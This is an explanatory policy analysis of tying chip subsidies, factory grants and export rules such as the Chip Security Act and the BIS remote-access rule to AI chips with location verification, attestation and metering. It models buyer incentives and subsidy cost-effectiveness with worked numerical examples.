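# Tying chip subsidies and public computing access to governed AI hardware

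## What governed AI chips are and who buys AI chips

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of those in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, an American chip designer. A governance feature lets an outside party verify or limit where an AI chip runs or what it does. The feature can be in the chip itself, its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) or its management software. Governed hardware means AI chips whose governance features are switched on and can be checked. AI chips with no such features in use are ungoverned hardware.

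Governments pay for chip factories, grant tax credits, run research computers and build data centres with foreign partners. Some proposals would turn this money and access into conditional subsidies, which go only to recipients who meet a requirement, in this case governed hardware. Others would pay for the governance features directly. Whether either approach would achieve anything depends partly on which companies can add a feature or turn it on, and which buyers the law already compels.

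### What the features do

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually from how long the chip takes to respond to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. If a chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because that round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds. Network congestion only slows replies, so it can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it is hard to make a distant chip seem close.

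The reasoning holds only if the server can verify which chip is responding. It can do this through attestation, a cryptographically signed message from the chip that identifies it and the software it runs. The server might send a fresh random number, which the chip would return with a fingerprint of its firmware, signed with a secret key that is meant never to leave the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could use it on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in the chip's place, and ship the chip itself to Shanghai.

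Usage metering records how much work a chip does. If each chip kept a signed tally of its operations, an auditor could compare the tallies and see that 10,000 chips had worked in step for two months, a pattern that points to the training of a large model. An operating licence is a digital permit that a chip needs to keep working. It might last 90 days, and the chip would slow down or stop if nobody renewed it. Tamper evidence shows afterwards that somebody has interfered with a chip. For example, a fine wire mesh around the chip could erase its secret key if somebody drilled through the mesh, and the chip would then fail its next attestation.

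Operating licences attract the strongest opposition, since whoever issues the permits can also withhold them. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that hackers would exploit any such mechanism. This is a serious objection to a remote off switch, but a much weaker one to a timed reply to a server, which gives nobody control over the chip.

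### A feature in the chip and a feature in use

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, already contains a device key and can produce attestations. These attestations don't help govern the chip's use if the operator never requests them. A chip's governance features can also be switched off, or be switched on without anyone outside the operator's company reading the results.

Nvidia markets Fleet Intelligence, a software tool it introduced in 2025, as a way for customers to monitor the health of thousands of GPUs. The software can also establish the GPUs' approximate location (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). However, it works only if the operator installs it, and the location data have no restraining effect until an official or an auditor looks at them.

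Recipients could therefore easily satisfy a subsidy condition that only required chips "with location verification" while leaving the function turned off. To be effective, a condition has to require that the chips report, and specify to whom, how often, and what happens when a chip fails to report. Missing reports are the most informative signal here, because a smuggler is unlikely to leave the reporting software running, but an inspector can learn from them only if the chip was already on a register.

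### From designer to AI developer

Several companies handle an AI chip before any model runs on it, and few of them have a say over governance features.

| Stage | Examples | Say over whether a feature exists | Say over whether it is in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Nvidia, AMD; Google and Amazon for their own clouds | Decisive | Some, through sales terms and software |
| Foundry (contract chip factory) | TSMC, Samsung | None; it makes what the designer orders | None |
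| Memory maker | SK Hynix, Micron | None | None |
| Server maker | Dell, Supermicro, Gigabyte | Only for parts outside the chip, such as seals on the case | Little after delivery |
| Cloud company | Microsoft, CoreWeave | Some, as a large customer | Decisive, day to day |
| AI developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | Little | Some, through rental contracts or in its own data centres |

The designer lays out a chip's circuits and writes its firmware, and so decides whether the chip has a given feature. Accounts differ on how easily Nvidia could add tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".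 Foster said this to MIT Technology Review, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection, though the company's later conduct is consistent with it.

Once a chip is in a data centre, the operator decides what runs on it. The two main kinds of operator are hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own clouds, so they decide both what is built into those chips and what runs on them. No outside designer could require Google to switch on a feature in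 a Google chip.

This division of labour complicates subsidy policy, because much public money for semiconductors goes to factories, and a foundry cannot add a governance feature to somebody else's design. It can, however, decline to make the chip. American export rules already use foundries to restrict chips in this way. Under a rule of November 2026, foundries and packaging firms need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The restriction depends on who the designer is, and nobody has yet extended it to what the design contains.

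### Ungoverned alternatives

A buyer who wants to avoid governance features can keep using chips that went into service before any features were required. Some of these chips can become governed later, but only if the owner cooperates. Fleet Intelligence runs on GPUs already in use, so location checks don't require new chips. But nobody can add a tamper-sensing mesh inside a chip that has left the factory.

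Buyers can also avoid governed chips by using Chinese-designed ones, above all Huawei's Ascend line, whose features the US government does not control. Washington has tried to make these chips legally risky to use. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, issued guidance that using Ascend chips "risks violating" its regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A Malaysian or Gulf data centre that also wants Nvidia chips has reason to take the warning seriously, but a company in China that cannot lawfully buy the best Nvidia chips anyway has far less to lose.

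Smuggled chips are ordinary American products taken to countries where US rules restrict their export. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and that an indictment of November 2025 described routes through Thailand and Malaysia. In a more recent case, Bloomberg found servers with Blackwell chips, a later Nvidia generation than the H100, in a Shanghai data centre. The servers had first gone to a Malaysian customer that looked like a legitimate buyer on paper. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped them to that customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

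### Three aims, and the buyers each one concerns

The American debate is mostly about diversion, in which exported chips end up in China or another restricted country. Location verification and attestation are well suited to preventing this. The buyers who matter for this purpose are overseas neoclouds, resellers and their customers, especially in countries through which chips have been diverted. Running location checks in Microsoft's Virginia data centres would do little to help.

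Chips in Virginia matter a great deal to a government that wants to oversee its own AI developers, for example to learn which companies are training very large models or to require permits for such training. The government usually knows, or can easily find out, where the chips are, but it wants to know what they are being used for. That calls for usage metering and software attestation, and perhaps for operating licences if it wants the power to halt a training run. The relevant buyers are a few rich, well-known companies, namely hyperscalers and the AI developers that rent from them or build their own sites.

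Verifying an international agreement is the most demanding aim. If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing used in any one training run, each side would have to trust readings from chips in the other's hands. Tamper evidence would therefore matter as much as the meter, and each side would suspect a feature that the other had designed alone. Nearly all AI chips would also have to be governed, because a party that wanted to cheat would use ungoverned ones. The buyers who matter would then include Chinese cloud companies and state data centres running Ascend chips, and an American subsidy is unlikely to influence what they buy.

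The same grant or tax credit can therefore make sense for one aim but not for another. A payment that persuaded every American hyperscaler to meter its chips would help a domestic regulator but do little about a reseller in Malaysia.

### What exporters and operators already have to do

A subsidy adds nothing where a rule already requires the same behaviour. The rules were changing quickly in the last weeks of 2026, and almost all of them were meant to serve the first aim, stopping diversion.

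On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also keep visiting customer sites to confirm that chips remain where they should be. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes both measures. The company had earlier resisted proposals for hardware trackers, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware.

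Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of an installed base of millions. That count dates from before the new requirement could have had much effect, so many operators presumably installed the software because they wanted the monitoring. A government that paid them to install it would have gained very little. The requirement is a company sales policy that Nvidia could relax, and as announced it does not cover neoclouds based in the United States or hyperscalers anywhere.

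Location checks also miss much of what worries US officials, because a Chinese company can rent the use of chips in another country, and those chips could all pass the check. From October 2023, US rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether renting out their computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing time to Chinese firms.

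The Commerce Department's remote-access rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November, addresses this trade. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Data centres that operate as one pool count as a single data centre.

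Exporters must obtain records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre withholds this information, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. On paper, the rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts renting above the threshold to Chinese companies, its existing chips can come under the licence requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

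The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports to BIS list the product, quantity, destination and end users. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar licence requirement, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. Nvidia has reportedly gone further and told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries for now. A subsidy for governed chips would make little difference to a neocloud in Johor while it cannot get the chips at all.

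None of this requires anyone to use a governance feature. The remote-access rule relies on customer checks, ownership records and monthly reports. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, similarly made applicants for certain chip licences list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. A company can defeat such records by lying to its data centre about its customers. Metering or attestation might catch some of those lies, so a subsidy tied to these features could still help.

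The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed new authority from Congress. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate did not. Nvidia now says it supports legislation to authorise the rule.

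The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would put location tracking itself into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites people familiar with the talks who say the bill underwent "minimal changes" on the way. When she reported this, Congress had neither released the final text of the defence bill nor voted on it.

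The most detailed guide to the content is therefore a version that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed as a House amendment in June, though details may differ in the final law. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require that AI data-centre chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether someone has diverted them. The term includes timed replies to a trusted server, periodic on-site inspections, and periodic statements by an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, provided that the company keeps secure control of them. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", but they are corporate declarations and involve no cryptography. The department could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties.

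A hyperscaler with a data centre in Malaysia might thus comply by declaration alone, and its chips would remain ungoverned hardware in the sense used here. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version requires only one mechanism and that its "periodic" inspections need not be random, which gives a dishonest operator time to move hardware before the auditors arrive. The point about inspections is sound and applies equally to the June version. The March version also required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version requires it only as far as the department's own recommendations go.

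The bill does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (confining a chip to a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location verification. Foundries have no obligations unless they also design the chip. If the President signs the bill in December 2026, the final rule is due by December 2027. The department could require stronger mechanisms after a further assessment, due within two years of enactment. It would then have up to two more years to impose them, so they might not arrive until late 2030. It could also waive the requirements, under several conditions, if they unduly burdened American chips while foreign chips without such mechanisms filled the market.

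Two provisions bear on subsidies. The department must "develop incentives for facilitating industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms, though it is unclear whether these incentives would be financial. The department must also report any recommendations for allowing chips with the mechanisms to be exported to more countries. Easier access to a market could be worth more to an exporter than a grant, and it would cost the Treasury nothing.

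The Act would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It contains no express requirement for chips in the United States, where the largest American AI developers do much of their training. A subsidy meant to stop diversion would therefore have to improve on rules that already bind many of the relevant buyers or soon will. As for overseeing domestic developers, none of the three measures requires American data centres to switch on any governance feature.

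## When a conditional subsidy changes what a buyer does

Where no rule compels an operator to use governed hardware, the operator will choose it only if it comes out ahead. Let s be the subsidy per chip, b the buyer's own benefit from the governance feature, c the extra cost of the feature, and v the value of being unmonitored, all in dollars. A buyer takes the governed chip when

s + b ≥ c + v

The benefit b can be mundane, since software that locates GPUs can also help an operator track faults and inventory. The cost c includes staff time, lost performance and any increase in the purchase price. It is probably small for location verification. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were the cheapest of the options in the Chip Security Act, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que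 sí puede rastrear* (2026).

For a smuggler, v is the profit from breaking the law, but honest buyers can have a high v too. A cloud company might fear that monitoring would expose its customers' trade secrets. A Chinese company has to consider its own government. After American politicians called for location checks, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its products contained backdoors, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

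The value of v also depends on the feature. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to propose next year that advanced processors verify an operating licence before they connect. A company that would accept a location check for $100 might want thousands of dollars to accept a licence that somebody else could refuse to renew.

Buyers with b ≥ c + v are already compliant. The rest have a shortfall of c + v − b, and the marginal buyers are those whose shortfall is no larger than s. Three invented buyers show how a subsidy of $1,000 per chip would work:

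| Buyer | b | c | v | Shortfall | Response to $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company serving banks that want attestation | $500 | $200 | $100 | None | Takes the money and does what it would have done anyway |
| Neocloud with secretive customers | $200 | $300 | $600 | $700 | Switches to governed chips |
| Reseller with a client in China | $0 | $300 | $10,000 | $10,300 | Refuses |

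The reseller is the most important buyer for an anti-diversion programme to reach. Boomhower and Davis (2013), in *Free Riders and the High Cost of Energy-Efficiency Subsidies*, assume for simplicity that every additional adopter brings the same public benefit. That is a reasonable starting point for air conditioners, but the AI chips most worth watching tend to have the highest v, so a flat subsidy reaches them last. For domestic oversight, the link between v and how much a chip is worth watching is weaker, because a law-abiding AI developer may dislike usage metering only out of commercial caution.

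*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes pilots that would subsidise governed chips first in public services where adoption is politically easiest, such as national health systems, agricultural advice and education. These buyers probably have a low v and would switch for a small subsidy. But few of them are suspected of smuggling GPUs, so their switching would probably do little to reduce smuggling.

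The inequality also has to hold for as long as the chip runs. Once a buyer has received an upfront grant, only the threat of a clawback (recovery of the grant after a breach) gives it a financial reason to keep its promise. Suppose that inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing when the neocloud in the table switches the feature off, so that its expected loss is $300. Even if the neocloud spent all of c at installation, it gains v − b, or $400, by switching the feature off. Since the gain is larger than the expected loss, it will do so. A government could avoid this by paying in instalments, each due only after a period of satisfactory reports.

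### What an additional governed chip costs

Suppose that already-compliant buyers take A chips and marginal buyers take M. The government usually can't tell the two groups apart, so it pays s on all A + M chips, although only M of them are additional. The cost per additional governed chip is

s × (A + M) / M

Additionality, the share of subsidised governed chips that would otherwise have been ungoverned, is M / (A + M). The cost per additional chip is therefore the subsidy per chip divided by additionality.

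In an illustrative market of 1,000,000 chips, buyers would choose governed hardware for 900,000 without a subsidy. A subsidy of $1,000 per governed chip persuades the buyers of another 50,000, and the buyers of the last 50,000 still refuse. The government pays the subsidy on 950,000 chips, for a total of $950 million. Additionality, the share of subsidised chips that are governed because of the subsidy, is about 5%, and each additional governed chip costs the government $19,000. Real programmes have had higher additionality, though often not high. In *The Effects of "Buy American"* (2026), Allcott, Kane and colleagues estimate that 72 to 84% of those who received recent American electric-car credits would have chosen an electric car anyway.

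Raising the subsidy can make it less cost-effective. If an increase from $1,000 to $2,000 per chip brought in another 20,000 chips, spending would rise by $990 million to $1.94 billion. That increase would come to $49,500 per added chip, because the buyers of the other 950,000 would also get the higher rate. Boomhower and Davis also found a weak response in Mexico, where raising an air-conditioner subsidy from $110 to $170 increased participation by only 21%.

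These figures are costs to the treasury, and they overstate the loss to society. The $900 million that goes to already-compliant buyers is a transfer, which makes them richer and taxpayers poorer by the same amount. In Boomhower and Davis's model, the loss from such a transfer is the harm that raising the money does to the economy, for instance when taxes discourage work. If each dollar of revenue costs the economy $1.20, the transfer wastes $180 million. A ministry with a fixed budget will still care about the full $900 million, since it could have spent the money on something else.

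The most direct remedy is to stop paying buyers who already comply. If the government can exclude half of their chips, it pays for 500,000 chips in total and the cost per additional chip falls to $10,000. If it can exclude 90%, the cost falls to $2,800.

Excluding buyers who would comply anyway requires a visible trait that separates them from marginal buyers. Sheldon, DeShazo and Carson (2016), in *Designing Policy Incentives for Cleaner Technologies*, model electric-car rebates and show that the more a buyer already likes the car, the smaller the best rebate for that buyer. They also simulate a crude form of exclusion, a $60,000 cap on the price of eligible cars. The cap cuts programme spending by 34%, but it also shuts out some marginal buyers, which reduces additional sales by 10%. Spending per additional sale falls by about 27%. If a rule for chips excluded half of the already-compliant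 chips and a fifth of the marginal ones, each additional chip would cost $12,250 instead of $10,000.

A chip buyer's identity helps indicate whether a subsidy would change what it does. An anti-diversion programme could exclude hyperscalers' American data centres and the overseas neoclouds that Nvidia already requires to use Fleet Intelligence. A programme for overseeing domestic AI developers can't exclude the hyperscalers, but it could pay each company only for governed chips beyond the number it had the year before. But a company expecting such a programme would gain by keeping its chips' governance features switched off until the baseline year had passed.

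A legal requirement can reduce additionality to zero. *Inframarginal Investments with Clean Energy Subsidies* (Bistline and Watten, 2024) examines American states that require a minimum share of renewable electricity. Where the requirement binds, the paper's theory predicts that all the subsidies go to projects developers would have built anyway, and its estimates are consistent with this. Similarly, if the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department specifically requires location verification for exported chips, subsidizing location verification would have no additionality for those chips, so M would be zero.

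### A new condition on existing money

So far, s has been new money that the government spends only to get the feature. A government can also attach a governance condition to money it already spends for another purpose, such as a grant that persuades a company to build a data centre at home instead of abroad. The government then pays little extra beyond the cost of checking compliance, even if most recipients already comply, but some recipients may leave because of the condition.

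A recipient that leaves the programme loses less than the full grant, because it would have spent part of the grant on the original purpose. Suppose the grant is worth $3,000 per chip and building at home costs the company $2,600 per chip more than building abroad, so the programme leaves it only $400 per chip better off. If the new condition creates a shortfall of $700 per chip, the company does better by refusing the grant and building abroad. The government then saves $3,000 per chip but gets neither the domestic data centre nor the governed chips.

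If building at home had cost only $1,500 more, the company would have had $1,500 to lose and would have accepted the condition. Writing k for the cost of meeting the programme's original terms, the recipient stays when

s + b ≥ c + v + k

An overgenerous programme can therefore impose much heavier conditions than a well-run one. When a ministry has bargained its grants down to the least that recipients would accept, they lose almost nothing by leaving, so even a mild condition may drive them out.

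Public procurement raises the same problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security government uses, but only "if they would not significantly hamper that procurement". It adds that the relevant standards often don't exist, including for tamper protection suited to AI chips. An agency that imposed the requirement now could find that no supplier qualified.

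When unwilling recipients leave the programme, its results also look better than they are. If all of them leave, the programme can report perfect compliance without having changed anyone's choice of chip. An evaluator would need to know who left or never applied, and what they bought instead.

### Governed chips in one building, ungoverned chips in another

A company can also stay in the programme but comply only at the subsidised site. For example, an operator with 100,000 chips might already plan to use governed hardware for 30,000 of them because some customers ask for attestation. If it wins a subsidy for a site that holds 20,000 chips, it can fill the site from those 30,000. The site would pass every inspection, but the operator would have no more governed chips than it would have had without the subsidy. It could also send any training run that it would rather not have metered to another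 site.

Electric car customers avoided a subsidy condition in a similar way. The American credit required North American assembly for purchased cars but not for leased ones. Allcott and colleagues report that the leased share of models assembled elsewhere rose by roughly 50 percentage points, while most carmakers did not move their assembly sites.

A government can close this gap by making the condition cover every chip that the recipient and its affiliates operate, but the condition then becomes far more expensive to accept. At $1,000 per chip, the operator in the example receives $20 million for its subsidised site. It would also have to convert its 70,000 other chips at a shortfall of $500 each, which comes to $35 million, so it leaves the programme. A company-wide condition is therefore more likely to keep a neocloud whose only site is the subsidised one than a hyperscaler whose subsidised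 site is a small part of its fleet.

### Who keeps the subsidy in a shortage

When chips are scarce, the seller may be able to raise the price of a governed chip and keep part of the subsidy. The buyer then decides based on what is left. Suppose the marginal buyers in the million-chip market have shortfalls spread evenly between zero and $1,000. If the seller adds $600 to the price, only buyers with shortfalls of up to $400 switch, so the subsidy adds 20,000 governed chips instead of 50,000. The government spends $920 million, or $46,000 per additional chip.

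The evidence on how often sellers manage this is mixed. Goolsbee's *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1997) estimated that a 10% investment tax credit raises equipment prices by 3.5 to 7%, with the largest increases for goods with long order backlogs, little import competition or many buyers who can claim the credit. Later work with revised data and more years found much weaker price effects, or no reliably detectable effect.

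Sallee (2008), in *The Incidence of Tax Credits for Hybrid Vehicles*, studied the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car that Toyota could not build fast enough when an American tax credit began. Buyers got nearly all of the credit, although standard theory predicts that a seller who cannot meet demand will keep it. Sallee suggests that Toyota held its price down because it expected a higher one to reduce later demand for hybrids. Nvidia may have a similar reason to hold its prices down, since some of its largest potential customers design their own chips. It may instead raise them if it decides that customers with few alternatives will pay.

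A shortage can weaken a subsidy's effect more if the feature itself is scarce. Boomhower and Davis note that the Prius credits did little or nothing to increase sales during the shortage, because there were no more cars to sell. A shortage of tamper-evident casings could have the same effect. If factories can make only 800,000 casings and buyers who already comply want 900,000, a subsidy for buyers would not add any casings. Location software avoids this problem because an operator can install it on any compatible chip, even when chips are scarce.

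Subsidy money that ends up with the seller may still do some good. A designer that earns an extra $600 on each governed chip has a reason to favour buyers who accept the feature when stock is scarce, and may even have a reason to put the feature in every chip.

### When the designer ships the feature to everyone

That possibility provides the strongest argument for small programmes. A designer sells one product line to many buyers, and a separate governed version would need its own design work, testing and stock. It may be simpler to build the feature into everything. The designer gains by doing so when

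G > F + u × N + L

Here G is the profit on sales that the designer would lose without the feature, F is the fixed cost of developing the feature, u is the extra cost per chip, and N is the number of chips sold. L is the profit lost when averse buyers choose a competitor's product or keep their old chips because of the feature.

Suppose a designer sells 1,000,000 chips a year at a profit of $10,000 each, and none of them has the feature yet. Developing the feature costs $100 million, and adding it to every chip at $20 apiece costs another $20 million. Averse buyers cancel orders for 20,000 chips, which costs the designer $200 million in profit. The right-hand side comes to $320 million.

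If subsidised buyers account for 1% of sales and would all go elsewhere without the feature, G is $100 million and the designer declines to add it. If they account for 10%, G is $1 billion and the designer puts the feature in every chip. The designer breaks even at a share of 3.2%. With a subsidy of $1,000 per chip, the 10% programme costs the government $100 million, or roughly $100 for each of the about 980,000 chips that carry the feature.

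The break-even share depends heavily on how many buyers are averse. It falls to 1.2% if there are none and rises to 6.2% if they make up 5% of sales. Nvidia's most likely averse buyers are Chinese customers. Eastland reports that the company earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026, though it has told investors not to expect revenue from China. If export controls close that market anyway, Nvidia has fewer averse buyers to lose, which strengthens the case for a universal feature.

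Nvidia would also object on security grounds, as it did to kill switches. Republic World reports that software experts have said the company could build a location check without compromising security. Still, a flaw in a feature that every chip carries would expose every customer at once, and a chip designer would reasonably count that risk against the feature.

G is also easy to overestimate, because the designer would not necessarily lose every subsidised sale by leaving the feature out. If no competitor offers a governed chip, a buyer may forgo the $1,000 and buy the designer's ordinary chip. Suppose that 100,000 chips qualify for the subsidy but the designer would lose only a fifth of those sales without the feature. G is then $200 million, and even the large programme fails.

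In a severe shortage, G falls close to zero and L also falls, because another customer will take any chip that a subsidised buyer turns down. The designer then has to weigh $120 million in development and unit costs against the part of the subsidy it can keep. If it keeps $600 on each of 100,000 chips, it gets only $60 million.

Export permission could put far more sales at stake. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS apply lighter restrictions to chips with security features and tougher ones to chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse. A designer without the features could then lose access to whole national markets. A buyer offered a subsidy can turn it down and buy the ordinary chip, but buyers in those markets could not lawfully get that chip. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers recommend advance market commitments, which are promises, made before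 a product exists, to buy a set quantity of it if it meets a specification. These could also raise G, as long as the government would not otherwise have bought the designer's ordinary chips.

The same Center for a New American Security report (CNAS, 2024) outlines a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre chips. The module would block a chip from operating unless its firmware, software and, where applicable, operating licence were valid and up to date. A module that strict would probably put off far more buyers than a location check, so the designer could justify it only if many more sales depended on it.

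A designer can also build a feature into every chip but require only some customers to use it, as Nvidia does with its location software. That satisfies subsidised buyers without driving away those who don't want the feature, so the inequality favours features that stay switched off in most chips. Putting device keys and tamper-sensing meshes in every chip still has lasting value, because they can't be added after manufacture, and a later rule or subsidy would only have to get operators to switch them on.

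## Conditions on grants to chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion for grants to companies that build, expand or modernise chip factories in the United States. The grants already carry national-security conditions, and a recipient that breaks them can lose its whole award. Commerce could try to add a governance condition. But most recipients make memory chips or manufacture processors that other companies designed, so they cannot decide whether an AI chip has a governance feature.

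### From application to payment

Commerce opened the programme in stages. Leading-edge factories could apply from 31 March 2023, plants that make older chips or package finished ones from 26 June, and makers of materials and equipment from 23 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). Applicants described their project, their finances and why they needed public money. Officials then negotiated a preliminary agreement, examined the company's claims and settled the terms of a final award.

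GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older-generation chips, signed a preliminary agreement in February 2024 and received a final award of up to $1.5 billion that November. The award supports a plan to invest about $13 billion in New York and Vermont over roughly ten years. Payments could begin only when the company reached its milestones, according to IndustryWeek's *US Finalizes $1.5 Billion Chips Award to GlobalFoundries*.

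Withholding money until a company delivers is an easy way to enforce a condition, much like paying for governed chips in instalments. But the milestones track how far a factory has been built and equipped. A company can collect its last payment within a few years and go on making chips there for decades, so eventually only the threat of clawback would enforce a condition on those chips.

Recipients also have to submit financial and programmatic reports, which NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the CHIPS office, uses to track each award. According to NIST's *GlobalFoundries Community Impact Report*, GlobalFoundries also agreed to report regularly on its workforce commitments. Reports on spending, construction and jobs would not show whether a chip still replies to a trusted server two years after it leaves the factory.

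### What recipients promised

The strictest conditions are the "guardrails" (15 CFR 231), a regulation Commerce published in the Federal Register (2023). For ten years after the award, a recipient may not make a significant deal involving "material expansion of semiconductor manufacturing capacity in a foreign country of concern", meaning China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Expansion for older types of chip is exempt if at least 85% of the new output, by value, goes into products used in that country.

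Material expansion means building a new plant, or adding more than 5% to an existing plant's capacity through new production space. The Department of Commerce's first definition mentioned only existing plants, and its *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* amended the definition to make clear that new plants counted. The ten-year limit was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*.

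The guardrails also bar a recipient from knowingly taking part in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" if the technology raises national-security concerns. These entities include companies on the main US export blacklist and companies in which the Chinese government holds 25% or more.

A prohibited expansion "will result in the recovery of the full amount of the Federal financial assistance", which becomes a debt to the US government and accrues interest. Commerce can waive recovery if the company signs, and keeps to, an agreement that reduces the security risk. It cannot waive recovery for a recipient's own prohibited research, because the Act requires it to "recover the full amount". Full recovery would be a poor penalty for breaching a governance condition. If 1% of a foundry's chips had faulty keys, officials would have to choose between demanding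 billions of dollars and doing nothing, and they would probably do nothing.

The guardrails are a useful model in another respect, because the expansion limit covers the recipient's whole corporate group, meaning companies linked by at least 80% ownership, wherever they operate. A company cannot comply at its subsidised site while expanding in China through a subsidiary. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, since a chip factory is very large and outsiders can report one to Commerce, whereas a switched-off location check is much harder to spot.

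Commerce added terms of its own in its 2023 call for applications. Companies that requested more than $150 million had to present a plan for affordable childcare for their factory and construction workers. They also had to share part of any profits far above their projections, up to 75% of the grant. The Act itself bars recipients from spending award money on dividends or share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. Commerce also favoured applicants that promised to limit all buybacks for five years.

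*CHIPS China Guardrails* (Ebrahimi, 2023) describes the guardrails as a voluntary bargain in which each chipmaker decides whether subsidised growth in the United States is worth giving up growth in China. Commerce made many concessions to keep companies interested, including exemptions for patent licences, work on industry standards and the servicing of equipment already sold. But it refused a request from TSMC and South Korea's chip industry association to limit the research ban to companies already covered by export controls, saying the ban was meant to reach further than export law. That refusal is a helpful precedent for anyone who wants grant conditions to go further than the Chip Security Act would.

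### Factories on one side, designers on the other

The guardrails apply only to companies that have a CHIPS agreement, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The large awards went to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung. Nvidia, AMD and Google, which design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, own no leading-edge factories and received no factory grants. A designer could in principle have qualified by building a research facility, since the Act's definition of an eligible company includes companies that build them.

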